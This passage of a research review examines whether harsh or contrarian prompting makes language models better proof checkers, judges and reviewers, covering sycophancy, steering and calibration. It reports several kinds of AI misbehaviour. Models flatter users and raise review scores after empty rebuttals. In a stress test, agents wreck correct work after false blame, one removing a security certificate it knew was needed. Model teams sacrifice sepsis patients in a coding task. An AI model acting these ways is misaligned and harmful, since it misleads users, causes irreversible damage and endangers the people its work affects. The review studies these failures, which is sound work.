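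How well the rule works depends on how often each check raises a false alarm. Suppose each check catches the error in a flawed proof 40% of the time, and the checks are independent. After n checks, the chance that at least one has caught the error is 1 − 0.6ⁿ. If each check wrongly flags a correct proof with probability f, the chance of a false rejection is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The table compares careful checkers (f = 3%) with careless ones (f = 20%).

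| Checks | Flawed proofs rejected | Correct proofs rejected, careful | Balanced accuracy, careful | Correct proofs rejected, careless | Balanced accuracy, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 3% | 69% | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 78% | 9% | 85% | 49% | 65% |
| 7 | 97% | 19% | 89% | 79% | 59% |

Seven checks are far better than one if they are careful, but slightly worse if they are careless. A majority vote of seven would catch only 29% of flawed proofs, fewer than a single check, because each check misses the error more often than not, so the checks that missed it would usually outvote those that caught it. Balanced accuracy would fall to 64% for careful checkers. For careless checkers, it would rise slightly to 63%, because the vote would cut false rejections from 20% to 3%.

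Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested such a rule in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Their most efficient version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. With up to seven checks, GPT-5-mini rejected 82% of flawed competition proofs, up from about 66% with one check (calculated from the reported scores). It also rejected 15% of correct proofs, up from 8%. Its d′ rose only from about 1.8 to 1.9, while its criterion fell from 0.49 to 0.07, so most of the change came from a stricter threshold. Majority voting made almost no difference.

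The measured gain may again be too small because some of the benchmark's labels are wrong. The researchers read 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but human graders had given full marks. In 10 of them, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed. In 6 it had found a minor slip, and in 4 its objection was nonsense. For Qwen3-30B, a much weaker model, 18 of 20 such objections were nonsense. A strict rule therefore works much better with a strong checker than with a weak one.

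Strict wording differs from a strict rule. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six models three grading prompts. Under the strictest, which required a step-by-step evaluation, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones, and balanced accuracy fell, most of all for GPT-5.2.

A checker can reject a flawed proof without finding the flaw, so Naik and colleagues also measured how often gpt-oss-120b identified the actual error in 140 flawed proofs. The harshest prompt, "Extreme Skeptic", told the model to assume that the proof was incorrect and "Accept nothing on faith." With that prompt, the model found 108 of the errors. Across a set of 12 prompts that included this one, it found 137. The other prompts told the model to look for particular kinds of fault, such as false lemmas or conclusions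 that don't follow. One asked it to repair the proof and reject any proof that needed repairs, which stopped the model from silently filling a gap and then approving the result.

These prompts were too strict to use as judges by themselves, since some rejected more than a third of correct proofs. The researchers therefore searched for a combination that would keep both false rejections and false acceptances low. The one they found used 12 checks and rejected only proofs that failed at least five. With it, gpt-oss-120b misjudged about 14% of correct proofs and about 14% of flawed ones, both lower rates than with a single ordinary prompt. For Qwen3.5-35B, balanced accuracy on one set of proofs rose from 75.5% to 85.2%.

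Because both kinds of error became less frequent, this is good evidence that telling a model to search for faults can improve its discrimination, not just shift its threshold. The gain came from varying the searches. Putting all the instructions into one prompt worked about as well as an ordinary prompt, and running the best single prompt 12 times worked less well than the varied set. The sceptical prompt in the final combination was also milder, telling the model to look for "*only* real flaws, not nitpicks" and to accept small gaps that a mathematician could easily fill.

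A strict checker's mistakes are often about what a proof may leave unstated. The checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs but accepted only 8 of 11 valid ones. It rejected one of the valid proofs because it took a stated condition literally, while the human expert had assumed a slightly stronger condition that usually holds in practice. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) calls a related mistake "over-strict penalization" and gives the example of a checker that rejects a valid argument for not repeating a routine derivation.

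A result can pass a strict check and still be wrong. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for research in economic theory, treats a hostile checker's objections as leads for a person to follow up. It also warns that the checker may share a mistaken assumption with the model that wrote the proof and so miss the error.

If one objection can reject a proof, it matters what counts as an objection. In one run described in *Viva La Vida* (2026), two checkers found mathematical faults in a proof, while a third failed because of a technical error. The system recorded all three as rejections, so the verdict looked unanimous. The proof was wrong, but the same technical error could have led the system to reject a correct one. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), another system for producing proofs, also lets a single fatal defect outweigh any number of general approvals, but it requires each objection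 to identify the section or claim that contains the defect.

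## Does a contrarian role cure excessive agreement?

People often ask a model to play devil's advocate because it has agreed with them too easily. For example, someone describes a business plan, gets praise, and suspects that a worse plan would have got the same praise. A model is being sycophantic when it agrees with a view because the user holds it rather than because the view is right.

Training is part of the cause of excessive agreement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's replies, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what scores well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this makes a model more sycophantic when replies that agree with the user are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones, even if raters don't always prefer flattery.

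A contrarian instruction pushes against agreement, which isn't the same as pushing against error:

| | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | Correct | Over-correction |
| User is wrong | Sycophancy | Correct |

Disagreeing more helps only if the extra disagreement falls on wrong claims. Suppose a user makes 100 claims, of which 80 are right, and the model disputes 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It responds correctly to 84 of the 100. A contrarian instruction then raises these rates to 70% and 20%. Sycophancy halves, with the model accepting 6 wrong claims instead of 12, but it now disputes 16 right claims instead of 4, and its correct responses fall to 78. Its d′, which measures how well it tells right claims from wrong ones, stays at about 1.4.

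As with a harsh grader, a shift toward disagreement would help if more of the claims were wrong. But many tests of sycophancy contain only wrong claims, so the shift would greatly improve scores on them whether or not it helps on a mix of right and wrong claims.

### Telling a model not to give in

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested what else changes when a prompt reduces sycophancy. Four commercial models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a suggested answer, either from the user or from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. The suggestion was wrong on half of the questions, which the model had answered correctly without it, and right on the other half, which the model had answered incorrectly.

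The researchers then added system prompts that warned against sycophancy and mentioned only the user. The models followed users less, but they also followed the trustworthy sources less. The two drops were closely correlated (0.87), but this figure rests on few data points, from four models and two prompts.

The models also differed in this way before any warning was added. Claude Opus 5 was less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5 partly because it was less likely to adopt suggestions in general. Opus adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet, but it also adopted a trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

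Shapira and colleagues think sycophancy is less about pleasing the user than its name suggests. A wrong suggestion swayed models more when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. It also swayed them about equally whether the answer was meant for the user or only for a private grader. In their view, a sycophantic model gives too much weight to an unsupported claim, and a warning makes it give less weight to claims in general.

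Tests on two small downloadable models fit this account. Researchers used only examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 of each model's billions of weights (the numbers it learns in training), then set those weights to zero. The models gave in to users less, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources.

Warning a model against sycophancy can also make its answers vague. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), users stated a wrong belief along with their question. An instruction against sycophancy reduced shifts from a right answer to the user's wrong one by up to 6.5 percentage points. But in two of the models, DeepSeek and Doubao, it increased shifts from a right answer to an uncertain one by up to 9.4 points, which a count of wrong answers alone would miss.

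The most promising prompt asks a model to work out what it would answer if the question had suggested the opposite assumption. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far a model's agreement moves when the wording of a question leans one way and then the other, with the content unchanged. Telling six models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having them consider the opposite assumption brought the effect of wording close to zero, and they still responded to real evidence. This resembles playing devil's advocate, except that the model doesn't have to defend the opposite view.

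Training a model to hold firm has had mixed results. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep a right answer when a user questioned it without giving a reason. They then measured how often the models corrected a wrong answer after seeing a note with the evidence. On a fact-checking task, the training lowered the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave in by 33 percentage points, but it also lowered the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers by 54 points. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training lowered the rate of giving in by 42 points and raised the rate of correction by 10.

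The trade-off is common but not inevitable. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a training method, SMART, that made models resist wrong suggestions while still accepting many right ones. When Qwen trained with SMART had answered wrongly and the user tentatively offered the right answer, it accepted that answer 79.6% of the time, a higher rate than with any other method tested.

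### Steering a model towards a sceptical role

None of those interventions gave the model a contrarian role. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) came closer, but instead of prompts it used activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs.

Each layer of a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record the activations while a model plays a sceptic, record them again while it answers as its usual self, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, v, that points from the usual self towards the sceptic. Adding some of it to the activations, h, pushes the model that way:

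h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly to push the model along a direction. Kelkar and colleagues took ready-made directions for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate from a public library. They compared these with one built specifically to reduce sycophancy, using about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

The test had 300 philosophical questions. In each one, the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched the opinion. The main measure was the log-odds of agreeing, which is the logarithm of the probability of the matching answer divided by that of the other answer. The table shows how much each direction reduced the log-odds and the share of answers that agreed with the user.

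| Direction | Gemma 2 27B: log-odds | Gemma 2 27B: agreeing answers | Qwen 3 32B: log-odds | Qwen 3 32B: agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | 0.88 | 8.9 points | 1.97 | 20.9 points |
| Skeptic | 0.71 | 9.6 points | 1.82 | 18.1 points |
| Judge | 0.56 | 9.3 points | 1.70 | 4.4 points |
| Devil's Advocate | 0.52 | 8.7 points | 2.27 | 16.6 points |
| Random (average of ten) | 0.15 | rose 3.0 points | 0.76 | 1.6 points |

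The three roles were on average 68% as effective as the purpose-built direction in Gemma and 98% as effective in Qwen, measured by log-odds. Measured by the answers the models chose, the averages were about 103% in Gemma and 62% in Qwen. The Judge direction, for example, greatly lowered Qwen's log-odds of agreeing but seldom changed its answer. Random directions also lowered Qwen's log-odds considerably, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way.

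Philosophical questions like these have no agreed answers, so the results don't show whether the models disagreed with the right people. The researchers tested Qwen for over-correction with eight true and eight false factual claims. It gave the correct fact in all 16 replies under the Skeptic and Judge directions, and in 13 under Devil's Advocate. The saved text of the other three replies doesn't show whether Qwen gave the correct fact.

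This is a very small test, and only its eight true claims test for over-correction. A model that wrongly disputed a fifth of all true claims would still get eight out of eight about 17% of the time. The claims were also easy enough that Qwen answered all 16 correctly without steering, so steering had no errors to fix. An AI reviewer graded the replies with access to the steering direction used for each one, and it gave credit for the right fact even if the reply also misleadingly agreed with the user.

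Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found some over-correction with a different steering direction, derived from the contrast between agreeing and disagreeing. Users told a small model, Llama-3-8B, both sides of each topic, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". Steering cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better. It also cut agreement by 14% on true statements that the model had accepted about as often.

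That is far better than disagreeing at random, but it still made the model less willing to confirm that vaccines don't cause autism. A higher threshold for agreeing could explain both results. If the model needs a stronger reason to agree, it will first stop agreeing with poorly supported claims, and then with some well-supported ones.

Neither study shows what a prompt would do. Someone who types "be a sceptic" can't set α, which Kelkar and colleagues tuned on other questions from the same sycophancy test. Role names were also an unreliable guide to the effect of steering. Steering Gemma towards a role called Contrarian reduced its agreement with users, but steering Qwen *away from* Contrarian had the same effect.

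### Warm models and cold ones

A harsh prompt also asks for a colder manner, and there is good evidence that a warm manner makes models less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on conversations with the model's replies rewritten to sound warmer. They tested the warm models on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on average, and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief.

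As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which they describe as direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Warm training had made the models less accurate, but cold training mostly left their accuracy unchanged. Llama-70B improved slightly, while Qwen-32B and GPT-4o stayed close to their original accuracy. This suggests that harshness isn't simply the opposite of flattery, since these models should otherwise have become more accurate.

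The cold models were not contrarian. The user beliefs included in the questions were also all wrong, so the test could not show whether a cold model had started to dispute users who were right.

Prompting a model to be warm has a weaker effect than training it to be. In an earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) gave two of the original models a system prompt with the same instructions for warmth. When users stated wrong beliefs, errors rose by up to 14 percentage points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than after training. The researchers did not test a cold prompt. If prompting for coldness is also weaker than training for it, telling a model to be cold would probably change its accuracy very little.

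### Models that oppose each other

A developer can have a second model disagree instead of telling one model to resist its user. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues (2024) had two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge model. They varied how strongly the prompt demanded disagreement and found that a moderate demand worked best.

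*DEBATE*, also from 2024, added a devil's advocate to a system that scores machine-written text, and the system's scores correlated better with human ratings than those of earlier methods. A correlation doesn't change if a judge lowers every score by the same amount, so uniform harshness can't explain the improvement. Both studies used models that are long out of date, and newer results are less encouraging. Laddha and colleagues had small judge models debate without assigned sides, and the group ended up less accurate than its best member.

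A critic can be severe without taking the opposite side. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), the critic's prompt describes it as "strict, skeptical, and meticulous", but also instructs it to assume neither that an answer is right nor that it is wrong, and to report an error only if it can identify a specific one. Unlike a devil's advocate, who has to argue against the answer regardless, this critic replies "No errors found." if it finds none.

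The largest recent test of criticism within teams of models used cooperative reviewers rather than opponents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the models had to choose what to give up.

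A team of nine, one manager and eight programmers, sacrificed patients more often than a single model, which tended to protect them. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single model's.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried having separate reviewers, fellow programmers or the manager approve each piece of work. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer who was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it.

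The likely reason is that the teams' main problem was not excessive agreement. Their members tested the finished program less often than a single model did, and when they noticed harm, they were less likely to try to repair it. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting repairs accounted for 84% of the gap. More criticism of each part does little if nobody takes responsibility for the whole program. A contrarian reviewer might have done better than a cooperative one, but the study did not include any contrarian reviewers.

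The study's safety score measures only the share of sepsis cases caught, so it can't show whether a safety lead made the programs better at recognising sepsis or just more likely to treat.

### Correct work under false criticism

A critic that always objects will sometimes object to correct work, and the model that receives the objection may then spoil that work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens on 365 tasks in which an AI agent had finished work correctly or taken over correct work from an earlier session. A message, file or project note then falsely blamed the work for a later problem, and the agent had no access to the facts that would disprove the accusation. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

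All 14 models damaged correct work in some runs. The rate was 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5, 19.7% for Claude Opus 5, 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate even though it recognised that no replacement was available and that removal would disable secure connections.

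Weaker models usually accepted the blame and then made the damaging change. When the strongest models did damage, they more often did so after finding and citing the evidence that the work was right. An agent can therefore recognize that an objection is wrong and still act on it, so a developer who adds a contrarian critic needs to check the other agents' actions as well as their statements.

Mao and colleagues told agents not to undo verified work unless they could point to new evidence that anyone could check. Across two models and four agent programs, this rule reduced the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. An automatic block on irreversible actions, triggered when the agent seemed to be giving in, reduced it to 10.8%.

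But this test included only false accusations, so refusing to act was always right. In real projects some accusations are true, and the same rule would sometimes delay a repair. Mao and colleagues suggest testing justified accusations next.

When some of the work is wrong, being challenged can help. Suppose that a model's first answer is right with probability p. A challenge makes it abandon right answers at a rate a and correct wrong ones at a rate r. The challenge raises accuracy if

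(1 − p) × r > p × a

If a model is right 80% of the time, challenging every answer improves its accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it abandons right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to be more than 19. Challenging every answer is therefore most useful with a model that is often wrong, unless the model is very good at telling which challenges are justified.

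Room to reason seems to help models correct themselves without also caving to users. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), models that must reply briefly have a single general tendency to change their answers, so anything that reduces caving also reduces self-correction. When models can reason at length, caving and self-correction become separate tendencies, and self-correction is the larger effect. In a chemistry example from *ReCrit* (2026), a model said that a molecule would produce three peaks in a certain kind of spectrum. When the user asked it to verify this, it re-examined the molecule's symmetry and reached the right answer, five.

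The content of the challenge may matter too. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon 4 of 20 correct answers, while more compliant models abandoned none. Criticism of the reasoning caused few such reversals in any model. This is weak evidence, with only 20 answers per model, but it favours criticising a particular step over expressing general doubt.

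### Whether a harsh verdict survives a reply

People can also argue back when their work is reviewed, and a reviewer that gives in too easily loses any benefit of its initial harshness. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, had two models score 100 conference submissions, then sent the models confident rebuttals that contained no new evidence. Scores rose for 81% of the papers and fell for none. The average rise was about half a point on a ten-point scale.

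The rise was about as large for papers the conference had rejected as for the best ones it had accepted. The empty rebuttals therefore seem to have lowered the models' threshold for acceptance without changing how well they ranked the papers. But if only some authors argue back, they gain an advantage unrelated to the quality of their papers.

Wang and colleagues didn't vary how severe the reviewers were, so it is unclear whether a harsh one would have kept its verdict. A harsh instruction stays in the prompt throughout the exchange, which might help. But a harsh reviewer also starts with more objections, some of them unfounded, and if it drops them all after a confident reply, its final verdict could be close to a neutral reviewer's.

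A reviewer that never changes its scores is no better than one that gives in too easily, because authors sometimes have a good answer. A proper test would give harsh and neutral reviewers the same papers, followed by rebuttals with and without real evidence. It would show that harshness helped only if the harsh reviewer changed its scores less than the neutral one after the rebuttals without evidence, and still responded to the rebuttals with evidence. The second condition is needed because a stubborn reviewer would also meet the first.

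## Does harshness improve calibration?

A harsh prompt could be useful even if it changes no verdicts. Language models tend to overstate how likely they are to be right, so a prompt that makes them less sure might bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. A user could then trust the high-confidence verdicts and check the rest by hand.

Part of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six downloadable models before and after this training. The training raised their accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised their calibration error by 13.1 points.

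### Measuring a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage, or for a phrase such as "somewhat high" that researchers convert into a number. Models use only a small part of the scale. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' percentages mostly fell between 80 and 100 and were usually multiples of 5.

Another method is to ask the model whether an answer is correct and read the probability it assigns to "true" as the next word. This gives finer distinctions, but the makers of commercial models don't always provide the probabilities. A researcher can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, which is one of the methods listed in *Jagged Judges* (2026). With this method, a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

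A model's calibration error depends a lot on how its confidence is measured. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B about every option in a set of multiple-choice questions, its calibration error was 11 points using the probability of "true", 41 using percentages and 45 using phrases.

To calculate this error, researchers sort the verdicts into groups with similar confidence. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

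ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

ECE stands for expected calibration error. Here is an invented judge that gave 100 verdicts:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 85% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 5 points |
| 65% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0 points |

Its ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 0, or 9 points.

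This judge was right 77 times in all. If it had given every verdict a confidence of 77%, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would have been useless for deciding which verdicts to check. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) leaves the best ECE unhighlighted in some of its comparisons because methods that make all the scores nearly the same can bring ECE close to zero.

So a test of calibration also needs a measure of ranking. The usual one is AUROC (the area under the ROC curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The judge in the table scores 0.57, and the version whose confidence is always 77% scores 0.5.

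### Lowering every confidence by the same amount

Suppose a harsh prompt lowers every confidence p by one unit of log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. This divides the estimated odds of being right by e, or about 2.7.

One judge reports 90% confidence and is right 77% of the time. Its stated odds are 9 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 2.20. Subtracting 1 leaves 1.20, which converts back to 77%, so the judge's adjusted confidence matches its accuracy.

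A second judge assigns 75% confidence to its answers and is right 75% of the time, so it has no calibration error. The harsh prompt lowers its log-odds from 1.10 to 0.10, which converts to 52% confidence and makes it underconfident by 23 points.

The prompt hasn't changed the ranking of the cases for either judge, so AUROC stays the same. Someone with a record of past verdicts and their results could therefore get the same benefit without the prompt, by fitting a correction such as

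new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

This is called Platt scaling. The harsh prompt in the example amounts to setting a = 1 and b = −1 regardless of the judge's record. Fitting a and b to each judge's record would give those values for the first judge and leave the second judge's scores unchanged. Like a cut-off on a judge's probability, Platt scaling changes how people use the scores but not what the judge can detect.

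Research on language models' internals makes it plausible that a harsh prompt would shift stated confidence on right and wrong answers alike. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in models' activations that raises or lowers stated confidence roughly in proportion to how strongly researchers push along it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of models' overconfidence to a small set of components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. A prompt might act on these components without affecting any information the model has about its errors.

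Some prompts lower confidence without asking the model to be harsh. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented an answer as the user's rather than the model's own, average confidence fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on how they measured it, and calibration improved. But they asked about all four options for each question, and only one was right, so average confidence should have been 25%. Almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. They didn't report a ranking measure, so it's unclear whether the models became better at spotting wrong answers.

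### People who argue against themselves

Psychologists have tried a similar remedy on people. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that people are overconfident because they look for reasons their answer is right and neglect reasons it is wrong. Volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that their choice was correct.

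In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way. For another ten, they first had to write down every reason they could think of for and against both answers. Their calibration improved markedly, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they gave a probability of 90% or more.

The second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. Writing one reason against the chosen answer improved calibration, while writing one in favour made no difference, presumably because people had already thought of one. Writing one of each had a slight effect that wasn't significant. In that group, the reasons against were often weaker and only qualified the reason in favour. People also found contrary reasons hard to produce, and 11 of the 66 asked for only contrary reasons wrote mostly supporting ones.

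The details of this result fit a general drop in confidence better than improved insight, so it is weaker evidence for arguing against yourself than it first appears. In the first experiment, people's confidence correlated strongly with how strong they rated their first reason for the chosen answer (0.66), but not with the rated strength of their first reason for the other answer (0.00) or against the chosen one (−0.02). Koriat and colleagues suggest that listing contrary reasons made people less confident overall, but that they still relied on the supporting reasons when deciding which answers to be more confident about.

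*Categorical Confidence* takes this doubt further, arguing that methods that reduce overconfidence, including considering contrary reasons and getting feedback, may only hint to people which way to move their numbers, without improving their sense of what they know. Koriat and colleagues describe a training programme that fits this idea. People got feedback on their calibration after each of 11 sessions, but nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, as if they had only learned to make a simple adjustment.

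Later research asked people to consider the opposite of what they believed. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), cited in *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025), tested this instruction on how people weigh new evidence about social issues and how they check their impressions of someone's personality. It reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This is some evidence for asking for specific counterarguments rather than demanding a better attitude, although the experiments measured bias, not calibration.

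Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect*, found a similar benefit among experts, whose estimates moved less towards a suggested number after they had listed arguments against it. But lawyers who had to give reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case were no better calibrated than those who didn't.

Considering the opposite might help more when people use it to make a second estimate. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites a 2009 experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which people assumed their first estimate was wrong, made another, and reduced their error by averaging the two. Unlike a general drop in confidence, a second estimate can add knowledge that the first left out.

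### "Could you be wrong?"

Hills brought this line of research to language models by asking ChatGPT-4o a question and following its answer with "Could you be wrong?" In one example, the model had to pair each word in a list with Sara or John. It gave the words about home and family to Sara and those about business to John. After the follow-up, it pointed out that it had relied on gender stereotypes.

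In another example, the model answered a medical question about a disorder that doesn't exist, and said the disorder appeared to be fictional only after Hills asked the model whether it could be wrong. In the third, Hills asked it to describe the "too much choice" effect, the idea that having more options makes people less likely to choose or less satisfied. The model presented the evidence for the effect, and mentioned failed replications only after the follow-up. Hills ran each example more than ten times, with consistent results.

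These examples show that the question produces counterarguments, but not that it improves calibration, because Hills didn't ask for confidence figures to compare with the share of answers that were right. All three first answers also contained errors or omissions, so a model that replied "Yes, I could be wrong" to everything would have done equally well.

*Jagged Judges* found that when judge models changed their verdicts under challenge, they went from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right. This is partly expected if most of the first verdicts were right. Still, a user who wants only a better confidence figure should probably keep the original verdict and ask for the figure separately.

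### Cautious and sceptical prompts

Few experiments have tested a harsh persona directly and reported both calibration error and ranking. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) comes fairly close by giving judge models different personalities. The best-calibrated personality reduced overconfidence more than it increased underconfidence. But the judges were given personality traits rather than instructions to grade severely, and some smaller judges were already underconfident when they were right.

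In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested five prompts that ranged from very cautious to very confident. The most cautious, which told the model to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers," lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence by 15 to 26 points on seven sets of questions. A milder prompt, which only told the model to avoid giving wrong answers with high confidence, lowered it by less than 2 points, as did the prompt meant to make the model more confident.

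On one set of questions, about counting objects, the very cautious prompt also improved the ranking. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-3.5 gave 100% confidence to answers that were right only half the time. Under the cautious prompt, answers with 100% confidence were right about 90% of the time, and those with 10% confidence about 10%. AUROC rose by 29% and ECE fell by 16%.

Shifting every confidence score by the same amount can't produce this gain, because verdicts with equal scores would still be tied. The cautious prompt seems to have made the model use more of the scale, revealing differences between verdicts that it had been scoring at 100. This is probably the strongest argument for using a harsh prompt to improve confidence scores. The benefit should be smaller for a model whose scores are already spread out, or when the researcher can read the probabilities directly.

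Zhou and colleagues report full results only for a method that combines all five prompts. It averages the five confidences, then multiplies the average by two measures of how well the replies agree. Neither measure can exceed 1, so this step can lower the average but never raise it. With GPT-4 reasoning step by step, the method cut ECE on law questions from 23.0 to 9.9 points but raised it from 6.1 to 9.3 on business ethics questions, where the model had been quite well calibrated. Average AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.81. Caution alone can't explain that rise, because agreement between replies is also evidence about whether an answer is right.

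Gentler warnings seem to have little effect. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) had four models forecast 100 events under 38 prompts. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Adding "Be cautious of overconfidence" didn't change the score. Neither self-critique nor a premortem, which asks why a forecast might turn out wrong, made a significant difference.

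The warning didn't make the forecasts more cautious. They were an average of 13.4 points from 50% under the ordinary prompt and 13.7 under the warning. The forecasts became bolder when the models criticised them, with an average distance of 16.5 points.

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small models check their own multiple-choice answers, either by asking them a plain question or by telling them to act as an auditor. On science questions, the wording changed AUROC by at most 0.026. On questions about common misconceptions, the audit prompt raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.62 for one model, Qwen-1.5B, but made little difference for most of the others. Phalod also found that self-checking sometimes improved AUROC while making calibration worse.

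### Looking for bugs before giving a number

The closest test of harsh prompting is *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed the proposed code change and estimated the chance that it was correct. The study compared a standard review prompt with an adversarial one, which began "Your job is to find problems" and included an instruction to look actively for flaws before giving an estimate.

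| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate, standard → adversarial | ECE in points, standard → adversarial | AUROC, standard → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% → 61% | 42 → 30 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% → 62% | 66 → 53 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% → 47% | 37 → 24 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

Calibration improved for all three models, but they had been so overconfident that any general drop in their estimates would have improved it. Kaddour and colleagues therefore checked whether the estimates fell more for failed attempts than for successful ones. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for both, 12 points for failed attempts and 11 for successful ones. Applying Platt scaling to GPT's standard estimates reduced expected calibration error to 1 point, compared with 30 for the adversarial prompt.

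The other two models' estimates fell more on failures than on successes, by 18 points compared with 5 for Gemini and 16 compared with 8 for Claude. That alone doesn't prove that the prompt helped them recognise failures. As in the earlier example, the same shift in log-odds lowers a 75% estimate by 23 points and a 90% estimate by 13, so estimates on failures would fall further if they had started a little lower. The rise in AUROC is better evidence because a uniform shift can't cause it. But neither model's extra drop on failures was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

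One case shows how the adversarial prompt could help. A proposed change to the Open Library website added a new identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The standard reviewer found this plausible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The adversarial reviewer, looking for faults, noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of the results, so it gave the change a 25% chance. The change failed.

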